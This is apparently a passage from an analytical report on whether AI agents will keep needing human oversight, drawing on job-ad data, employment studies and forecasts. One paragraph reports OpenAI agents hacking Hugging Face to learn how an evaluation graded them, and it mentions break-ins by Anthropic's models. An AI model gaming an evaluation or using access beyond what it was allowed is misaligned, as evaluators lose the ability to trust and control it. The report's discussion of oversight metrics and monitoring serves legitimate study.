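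The AI skills in demand have also changed. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the growth in mentions of AI in US job ads between mid-2020 and early 2022 to machine learning and modeling jobs, which mostly involve building AI. That hiring then declined, and demand for skill with generative AI has driven the growth since mid-2023. Ads from 2021 therefore contain almost no evidence about oversight, and comparing them with today's would mix two kinds of work.

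### Fewer ads, more of them for AI skills

A rising share can also hide a fall in hiring. Suppose an industry posts 100 job ads one year and 60 the next, and the share asking for AI skills rises from 10% to 25%. AI-skill ads rise from 10 to 15, while other ads fall from 90 to 45. A journalist could correctly report that the AI share rose by 150%, that the number of AI-skill ads rose by 50%, or that total demand fell by 40%.

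The industry gained five job ads asking for AI skills and lost 45 others. Several explanations would produce these numbers. The five new hires may check agents that now do the work of the other 45, or they may be engineers who will build software that replaces more people next year. The industry may also just be shrinking while employers copy the wording of each other's ads.

Australia is a milder real case. Job ads on SEEK fell 6.4% in the year to October 2026, while ads mentioning AI skills rose 72.6% to reach 2.6% of the total. For every 1,000 ads in October 2025, there were 936 a year later. Ads mentioning AI skills rose from about 14 to 24, while other ads fell by about 74. Ads for the jobs most exposed to automation fell 13.6%, compared with 4.5% for the least exposed, so employers may be automating some of this work. But SEEK's chief economist also blamed higher inflation and interest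 rates for the recent weakness.

The number of job ads can also fall without any loss of jobs. A firm with 1,000 employees that loses 10% of them each year has to fill 100 posts to stay the same size. If people become more reluctant to leave and only 6% do, it has to fill 60. Its ads have fallen by 40%, but it still employs 1,000 people.

### Pay premiums and a test with invented CVs

Employers also offer more money for AI skills. *Pay and Beyond* estimates that by the end of 2025, US ads requesting them offered almost 30% higher pay than comparable ads. The comparison adjusts for industry, education, experience, state and date, but apparently not for occupation. At a bank, a machine learning engineer and a branch manager may need the same level of education and experience, so part of the premium could be the usual pay gap between those jobs. Measuring a premium for checking agents would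 require comparing ads for the same occupation with and without checking as part of the job.

Even a well-measured wage premium reflects how scarce a skill is as well as how much it is needed. If every accountant learned to check an agent's work, employers would have no reason to pay extra for the skill, even though the agents would still need just as much checking.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids many of these problems. In August and September 2025, the researchers showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in the UK and the US, and asked which candidate they would interview. The candidates were applying to be an office assistant, a graphic designer or a software engineer. The researchers randomly varied whether a CV listed AI skills and whether a certificate backed them up. Across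 22,195 comparisons, AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points.

Because the CVs were random, the effect can't come from AI-skilled applicants being better in some other way. It seems to depend partly on recruiters' own attitudes to AI. Recruiters who often used AI favored AI-skilled candidates more strongly than those who rarely used it. Among recruiters hiring graphic designers, 43.8% expressed negative views of AI skills, and AI skills without a certificate made almost no difference to a designer's chances. In hiring for other jobs, certificates generally added little, so recruiters were rewarding a claim they hadn't verified.

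However, the experiment provides little evidence about oversight. The CVs listed skills such as AI-powered scheduling, image generation and connecting language models to applications, but none of the paper's examples involves catching an AI system's mistakes. The recruiters also had to choose one candidate from each pair, so any gain for an AI-skilled candidate was a loss for someone else. A firm that wanted one AI-skilled person to replace three colleagues would make the same choices as a firm that was expanding. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, helped fund the study, though the random design limits how much this could have affected the results.

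A small change would make the experiment much more relevant. Some CVs would describe building agents, others using AI to produce work faster, and others finding errors in what agents produced. Recruiters would set a salary for each candidate and could decide to hire nobody. If they offered clearly higher salaries to candidates who had caught errors, that would be good evidence that employers value checking itself.

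### Why the argument from hiring is weak

The argument first assumes that employers pay for AI proficiency because people must direct and check AI. Some surely do, but much of the published demand is for building AI or using it, some is about recruiting software, and a quarter of Indeed's sample was too vague to classify. Some companies may also add "AI" to every ad to look modern to applicants or investors, which they can do without spending anything or raising salaries.

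Proficiency with AI may also let fewer people do the same work. An accountant who uses AI to do two people's work is valuable to an employer even if no one checks the AI more than they used to check a spreadsheet. The extra pay then rewards output. The accountant may still be indispensable, but the extra pay doesn't show how much of the need for them comes from the AI's mistakes.

The argument also assumes that demand for AI proficiency would vanish if agents could work alone. It probably would eventually, except for some skill in deciding what to assign. But demand could stay high throughout the transition to full autonomy. If an employer hands a tenth of its work to agents each year, and each tenth needs checking only in its first year, the employer needs the same number of checkers every year for ten years. By the tenth year, agents do nine-tenths of the work unchecked, but the employer's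 job ads look the same as in the first year.

Firms are therefore fairly likely to hire for AI skills whether or not agents need lasting oversight. If the probability of such hiring is, say, 90% when they do and 70% when they don't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.3, which raises a 50% initial probability of lasting need to 56%. Hiring specifically to check agents would be stronger evidence, particularly at firms that had used the same agents on the same work for several years, since they would have had time to stop.

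A fall in such ads would be equally hard to interpret. Employers seldom list skill with email because they assume every applicant has it. They may eventually stop mentioning AI for the same reason, while people still check agents every day.

### What has happened to employment

Headcount is needed alongside the share of ads because it shows whether employers have more or fewer people in total. The most detailed evidence is a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of payroll records from the company ADP. Their sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They divide occupations into five groups ranked by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with.

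The study finds no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the study's headline gap. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, and little of it came from people leaving or losing their jobs.

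We would expect this pattern if agents did work that juniors used to do and experienced staff checked it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that employment grew faster for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. But we would see much the same pattern if the juniors' tasks no longer needed anyone and the experienced staff did other work.

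How much of the gap AI caused is also uncertain. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that ads for the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT, and argue that the fall in employment was a delayed result of that slowdown. This is a good objection to blaming AI for the start of the decline, but it explains the recent decline less well, because the gap widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, four years after the ads peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their sample than in national surveys, and they don't claim that AI caused it.

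*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But firms were also ending fewer contracts, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. The drop in hiring is bad news for young people looking for a first permanent job, but it doesn't show that French firms need fewer people.

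Canadian evidence gives less reason to blame AI. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a Statistics Canada study from November that found little evidence that AI was behind the decline. An earlier study from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI.

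Comparing employment with an earlier trend can mislead too. Suppose a country's white-collar employment falls from 10 million to 9.8 million, when the old trend would have taken it to 10.3 million. The shortfall is 500,000 jobs, but 300,000 of them are expected growth that didn't happen, so the figure depends heavily on whether the old trend would have continued without AI.

None of these studies isolates oversight, because none of them records what people do during the working day. Payroll records list an accountant who prepares accounts and an accountant who checks an agent's accounts under the same job title, so employment would not change if every accountant moved from preparing to checking. Exposure measures which tasks AI could affect, and an exposed occupation may involve a lot of checking or none. Total employment also combines jobs that agents have removed with jobs that oversight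 has created, so a firm that cut 20 writers and hired 20 reviewers would have the same total as if it had never used an agent.

### Firms that brought people back

Some companies have replaced people with AI and then reversed the decision, which seems to show directly that the AI couldn't manage alone. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

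The Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed its mind faster. In July 2025, it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The employees' union objected that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August, the bank apologized, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and reversed the cuts.

Both cases are stronger evidence than a job ad, because the companies tried to manage with fewer people and publicly admitted that it hadn't worked as planned. But they wanted people back to talk to customers, and nothing suggests they wanted them to supervise the AI. The cases show that the systems could not take over the whole service. They are also old, and an assistant from 2024 is a poor guide to what an agent can do at the end of 2026.

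These cases also don't show how often replacement fails, because reporters write about a bank that apologizes but are unlikely to hear about a company that replaces people without trouble. Some of the original cuts may not have been about AI. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, warns that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies they make for other reasons. Such a firm may hire again simply because business has picked up.

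To find how often firms refill jobs they said AI would replace, researchers could list every large firm that announced such a replacement for a particular group of staff in a given year, and follow them for two years. They would record how many firms refilled those jobs, how many people each firm hired for every 100 it had cut, and whether the new staff did the old work or checked the AI. If 60 of 100 firms refilled most of the jobs, agents would be falling short of what employers expected, whereas if only five did, the famous reversals would be exceptions.

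### Paid hours of oversight per unit of output

What employers spend on oversight is easier to interpret than what they advertise. A better measure would be the paid hours that people spend directing and checking agents for each unit of accepted work:

oversight hours per unit = hours spent directing and checking ÷ units accepted.

This measure counts the same hours as a proper supervision ratio would, whatever the job title of the person doing the work. Unlike that ratio, it doesn't improve when agents become slower.

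The example below shows why the division matters. A firm's agents write reports, and each member of its oversight staff works 2,000 hours a year. From the first year to the second, the agents improve and the firm sells more reports.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted reports | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Hours spent directing and checking | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Full-time oversight staff | 10 | 15 |
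| Oversight hours per report | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The firm now employs 50% more people to oversee its agents, an increase of five, but each report takes half as many hours of oversight. The hours per report are the better guide to how close the agents are to working alone, because the hiring on its own would wrongly suggest that they need more supervision. The hiring figure is still useful because it shows that oversight jobs can increase even when each report needs less oversight.

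Employers could measure these hours by asking a random sample of staff to keep a diary for a week, several times a year. METR's trials with developers suggest that people are poor at estimating such time from memory, so short diaries would be better than an annual survey. Statistical offices could add a similar question to their labor force surveys, asking how many of last week's paid hours went on instructing, checking or correcting AI. A national survey would have no single unit of output to divide these hours by, but it could report them by occupation, and it would distinguish accountants who check accounts from those who prepare them.

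Like the intervention rate and the supervision ratio, the measure depends on independent quality audits and a constant mix of work. Legally required hours should go in a separate column. The measure records the hours people spend, and the only way to find out how many of those hours are needed would be to withdraw some of the checking at random.

Oversight time should also be compared with the time it took to supervise people. Long before agents existed, senior staff spent part of their week assigning work to juniors and correcting it. If a manager used to spend 1.5 hours on each report a junior wrote and now spends one hour on each report an agent writes, the agents still need oversight, but less than the employees they replaced.

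## Whether the need will last

The invented firm whose agents write reports cut its oversight from an hour per report to half an hour. If that time keeps halving every year, each report will need less than a minute of oversight in five years. It could also settle at 20 minutes, because someone still has to decide what each report should cover. The firm's figures so far fit both outcomes, so proving that agents need people today doesn't show whether they still will in 2031.

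### Level, trend and floor

The level of a sign is its value now, such as an intervention rate of 60%. Its trend is how that value changes over time, and its floor is the value at which it would settle even if agents stopped making mistakes. A rate of 60% that halves every year falls to 7.5% in three years, whereas a rate of 10% that hasn't moved for three years may already be at its floor. An employer hiring supervisors this month needs to know the level, while a student thinking of becoming one needs to know the trend and the floor. The unaided completion rate and the automation rate rise as agents improve, so they have a ceiling below 100% instead of a floor.

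Public statements often describe only how much humans are needed now. Udinmwen quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development", which would be true today whether they remain central for two more years or twenty.

Some oversight will remain as long as people keep certain decisions for themselves, even if agents improve. The Rundown AI relays an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. A better model might do the repair faster, but it would still ask before deploying until Anthropic let it deploy fixes alone. According to OpenAI's September report, people there still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

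Employers can estimate the floor on the intervention rate by counting reserved choices separately from corrections. Suppose people correct mistakes on 50 of 100 tasks and make a reserved choice on another 12. A year later, they correct mistakes on 25 and make a reserved choice on another 12. The intervention rate has fallen from 62% to 37%. Because the reserved choices haven't changed, the rate is heading for 12%, even though a straight line through the two figures reaches zero in about 18 months.

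The floor on the intervention rate can also fall. In interviews summarized by The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's Codex agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's edge in ideas would last. A floor can also disappear from the logs while a person still makes the decision. If the engineer writes "deploy if all tests pass" in the brief, Claude no longer has to ask, so the intervention rate drops, but the engineer has still decided when to deploy.

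### The case for lasting oversight

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for lasting human control in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy but remained tools, and they reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. When machines took over physical labor, many people moved to operating and monitoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do.

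In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains this view, barring a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that jobs will instead change radically and people will have to adapt.

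The gap between a lab result and a changed workplace mostly explains why people will stay involved for a long time, but it doesn't show that agents will need them. If firms take ten years to reorganize around agents, people will still be checking agents' work in 2036, even if those checks stop catching errors in 2029. The argument about control is better evidence of need because it describes something useful for people to do.

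Recent incidents support it to some extent. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The AI safety community has largely treated such incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between that community's view and that of cybersecurity specialists. More capable agents can do more damage when they misbehave, which raises the loss from an error, L, even as errors become rarer. But better barriers between agents and the internet may be much of the remedy, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's models.

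Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, add that full automation is only one direction the technology could take. They think too much research goes into replacing people and too little into making teams of people and AI models more capable. If they are right, how long people stay involved depends partly on what companies choose to build. That makes forecasting harder, because a tool designed to consult its user will show a high floor of human involvement even if it could work with less.

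Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer for a different reason. On November 27, he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, held a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI companies have a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data. Better AI systems use that pool more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better systems, until about ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

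Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, even though Erdil expects that by next year AI systems will beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The date is a poor guide to any single occupation, because full automation arrives only when every job has been automated. Agents could stop needing supervision in bookkeeping, for example, many years before 2040.

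### The case for a short-lived need

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects a much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

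Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration coming from AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their forecasts from August had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then tried several ways of projecting the trend:

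- A straight-line projection of AI systems' research judgment reaches the milestone by the end of 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out gives late 2027.
- Extending researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but at least two rest on evidence from one company, so they aren't independent. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The Rundown AI points out that METR's assessment wasn't a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

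A company could also still need human oversight after reaching the milestone. It reaches the milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. That compares AI with people, but the need for oversight depends on how AI alone compares with AI under supervision. Agents could be far better than any human team and still do better work with a person choosing the projects. An OpenAI survey of 101 people has the same limitation. The median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which indicates how valuable the agents are but not how much supervision they need.

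Lifland and colleagues also warn that companies are not on track to align such a system. If they are right, the system would become able to work alone when leaving it unsupervised was especially dangerous. They forecast that people will soon stop being useful for finishing the work, and they would like the industry to pause before that happens.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position this autumn and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). His argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Patel concedes that these systems have mostly answered well-defined questions, and the philosopher Toby Ord finds very little evidence that they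 can ask powerful new ones. But Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want a method that makes models better and can measure whether it does, whereas mathematicians want to understand concepts.

### From AI research to other work

Even if agents take over AI research completely, accountants and nurses could still have plenty of agents' work to check. Patel (2026) accepts this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, saying that AI systems are currently worse than people at almost everything. Patel's example is that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do a video editor's job.

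Patel's forecast therefore also depends on automated AI research producing systems that are good at ordinary work. There is reason to expect this, because methods invented for one purpose often work for others. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, and it was later used to generate text and images. Patel imagines automated research compressing the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

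Cindy Wu objects that someone first has to define a measure of progress that an AI can't game, and that supplying the data and practice tasks for this is most of the work. Patel answers with a study of language models' initial training from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures, and that the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can do that without expertise in other fields, so perhaps an automated researcher could too. This is reasonable evidence about learning from text, but weaker evidence about jobs that depend on a client's unwritten knowledge or a company's habits, and where nobody has written down what a good result looks like.

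### What each view predicts

None of these forecasters has published predictions for all four signs in the table. The entries are what their positions seem to imply.

| View | Interventions | Long tasks | Accepted work | Hiring | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Corrections fall, but people keep setting goals and limits | Agents do longer tasks within limits that people set | Rises, with people deciding what is good enough | More jobs consist of directing and controlling AI | Firms in several industries stop overseeing consequential work, and audits find no worse results |
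| Erdil | Fall at different speeds, with some work still needing people in the 2030s | Keep getting longer, without an explosion | Rises unevenly across kinds of work | Demand for people continues into the 2030s | Before 2029, AI research speeds up many times over on roughly the same computing power |
| AI Futures Project | Add little to AI research from 2027, and perhaps to any office work by 2028 | Agents run whole research projects | Could match top experts on nearly all office work by 2028 | AI companies stop needing human researchers | At the end of 2027, with no deliberate slowdown, AI research is still clearly better with people involved |
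| Patel | Add little to AI research within about two years, and to other work by 2030 | Research projects come first, other work soon after | Stays uneven, then rises quickly everywhere | Demand for human experts falls sharply by 2030 | Agents take over AI research, but a year or two later still can't do an ordinary office job |

Several of these signs will look much the same for the next year, whoever is right about how long the need for oversight will last. Everyone cited here expects agents to do longer tasks, so METR's short doubling time doesn't settle the question. Hiring doesn't settle it either. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human labor should become more valuable shortly before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive while some steps still depend on people. A company could therefore be hiring researchers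 eagerly a few months before it stopped needing any.

The best early test is whether human supervision still improves the results of AI research. If agents working alone did as well as supervised agents on a fixed set of research projects by the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence for the AI Futures Project's view and moderate evidence against Erdil's. It would be much weaker evidence for or against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which concerns the whole economy.

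### Extending OpenAI's trend

OpenAI's tasks of four to eight hours offer a trend to work with. The unaided completion rate on them was 13% in March and 35% in October. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, it makes sense to extend the logarithm of its odds, or log-odds, which METR's curve also uses:

March: ln(0.13 / 0.87) = −1.90

October: ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.62

That is a gain of 1.28 in seven months, or 0.183 a month. A rate of 95% has log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94, which is 3.56 more than in October. At 0.183 a month, the agents would reach 95% about 19 months after October, near the middle of 2028.

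The tasks of two to four hours are a reason to doubt this. Their completion rate rose from 23% to 46%, more slowly in log-odds, and the same calculation puts them at 95% after almost 21 months. The two trends would cross around December 2027, after which agents would complete long tasks more often than short ones. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the trends probably won't continue.

Two data points also fit many different curves. The table shows how the date moves with the assumption.

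| Assumption | Four-to-eight-hour tasks reach 95% |
|---|---|
| The log-odds keep rising at the same pace | Mid-2028 |
| Half the gain in log-odds came from a shift to easier tasks, which has now stopped | Early 2030 |
| The share not completed unaided keeps falling by a quarter every seven months | Late 2031 |
| People reserve a choice in 15% of tasks | Never |

Small errors in the measured rates also change the projected date. Under the first assumption, true rates of 16% and 32% would give early 2029, and true rates of 10% and 38% would give December 2027.

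A changing mix of tasks could account for the entire rise. Suppose agents complete 70% of the easier four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided and 5% of the harder ones, and neither figure changes. If researchers raise the easier tasks' share of the work from 12% to 46%, the overall rate rises from 13% to 35%. Adding more easy tasks could raise it to at most 70%, the rate if every task were easy. A shift to harder tasks could hide progress.

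If some tasks always need a person, the projection will eventually be too high, and the error will be hard to detect early. Suppose 15% of tasks include a choice that OpenAI reserves for people, so the unaided rate can't exceed 85%. A curve with that ceiling passes through 13% and 35% just as well as the original one. It predicts 59% for April 2027, compared with 62% without the ceiling, and a difference that small could easily be noise. By October 2027 the predictions are 75% with the ceiling and 83% without it, a difference that a company with enough tasks could detect.

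Using log-odds also assumes that success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's evidence for such surges, in which models go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. It also presents research that challenges this evidence.

Even if agents reached 95% in 2028, the figure would cover only AI research tasks that OpenAI's staff had chosen to delegate. Someone might still have to find the other 5%. In the earlier example, a review cost $20 and an error cost $500. An agent that was right 95% of the time wouldn't need the review in that case, but it would if each error cost $5,000.

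### Proposals for tracking the signs

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research. Several of them concern the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The metrics most useful for judging whether the need will last are these:

- **Team comparisons.** AI working alone, people working alone and the two together attempt the same research tasks.
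- **Defects by level of review.** Companies record what share of AI-generated outputs have defects, what kind of review each output had and when someone found the defect.
- **Researchers' time.** Software classifies what is on researchers' screens, to show how much time they spend directing AI and reviewing its work.
- **Permission lists.** Companies list which actions AI may take without human approval.

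Chan and colleagues caution that better results from people and AI working together show the value of oversight only if the people's main job was to oversee. If they mostly worked in parallel with the AI, the improvement could come from the extra labor.

People tend to review the riskiest outputs most closely, so the defect records would be a fair test of review only if companies assigned the level of review at random for a sample of outputs. Chan and colleagues rate this metric as the one that would take companies the most effort to track, and permission lists as among the easiest. Companies may publish the lists of what AI is allowed to do but leave out the defect data that would show whether those permissions were wise. Some of the data is commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the industry.

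OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, according to EconoTimes, but it gave no date for its next update. A fixed schedule would help, because a company that chooses when to report can wait until its results look good.

Forecasters were already arguing about what to watch around the start of 2025, when a skeptic in an online exchange listed four weaknesses that had hardly improved: original ideas, reliability, problems unlike any in the training data, and making good use of extra time. A forecaster replied that steady progress can look like none until a system gets close to human level, which is a good reason to measure trends even while performance is poor. The forecaster also asked which feat would change the skeptic's mind if AI achieved it that year. Without an agreed feat, the argument over original ideas is hard to settle. AI has since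 solved a Millennium Prize problem, and Patel and Ord still draw different lessons from it.

### Why thresholds should come first

People who choose a threshold after seeing the data can nearly always find one that supports what they already believe. They can also choose which signs to report. If five independent signs each have a 5% chance of crossing their threshold by luck, there is a 23% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95⁵).

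The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his threshold for this milestone from an 80% time horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged uncertainty about which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

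The group announced the change and gave its reason, and it may well have been right. A forecaster who learns that a one-year horizon is enough should say so. But the new threshold came from the same model whose results it would help to interpret, so the forecast was no longer independent of the evidence. Reporting the verdict under both thresholds would show readers how much of the change in verdict came from new data.

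Skeptics can move thresholds too. Narayanan's view holds unless there is a discontinuity, and without an agreed definition of one, supporters and critics could each interpret any result in their own favor. They could settle this now by agreeing, for instance, that it would count as a discontinuity if AI research went five times as fast for a year without a matching increase in computing power.

An employer can base the threshold on the cost of oversight. If supervision costs $20 per task and a failed task costs $500, supervision has to raise the success rate by at least 4 percentage points to pay for itself ($20 ÷ $500). Before the test starts, the employer could write down that it will stop supervising this kind of task if the 95% confidence interval for the improvement lies entirely below 4 points in two tests, six months apart. With agents that succeed about 95% of the time, each test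 would need around 470 tasks with supervision and 470 without. The employer should also record the mix of tasks and the definition of success, since changing either would change what the threshold means even if it stayed at 4 points.
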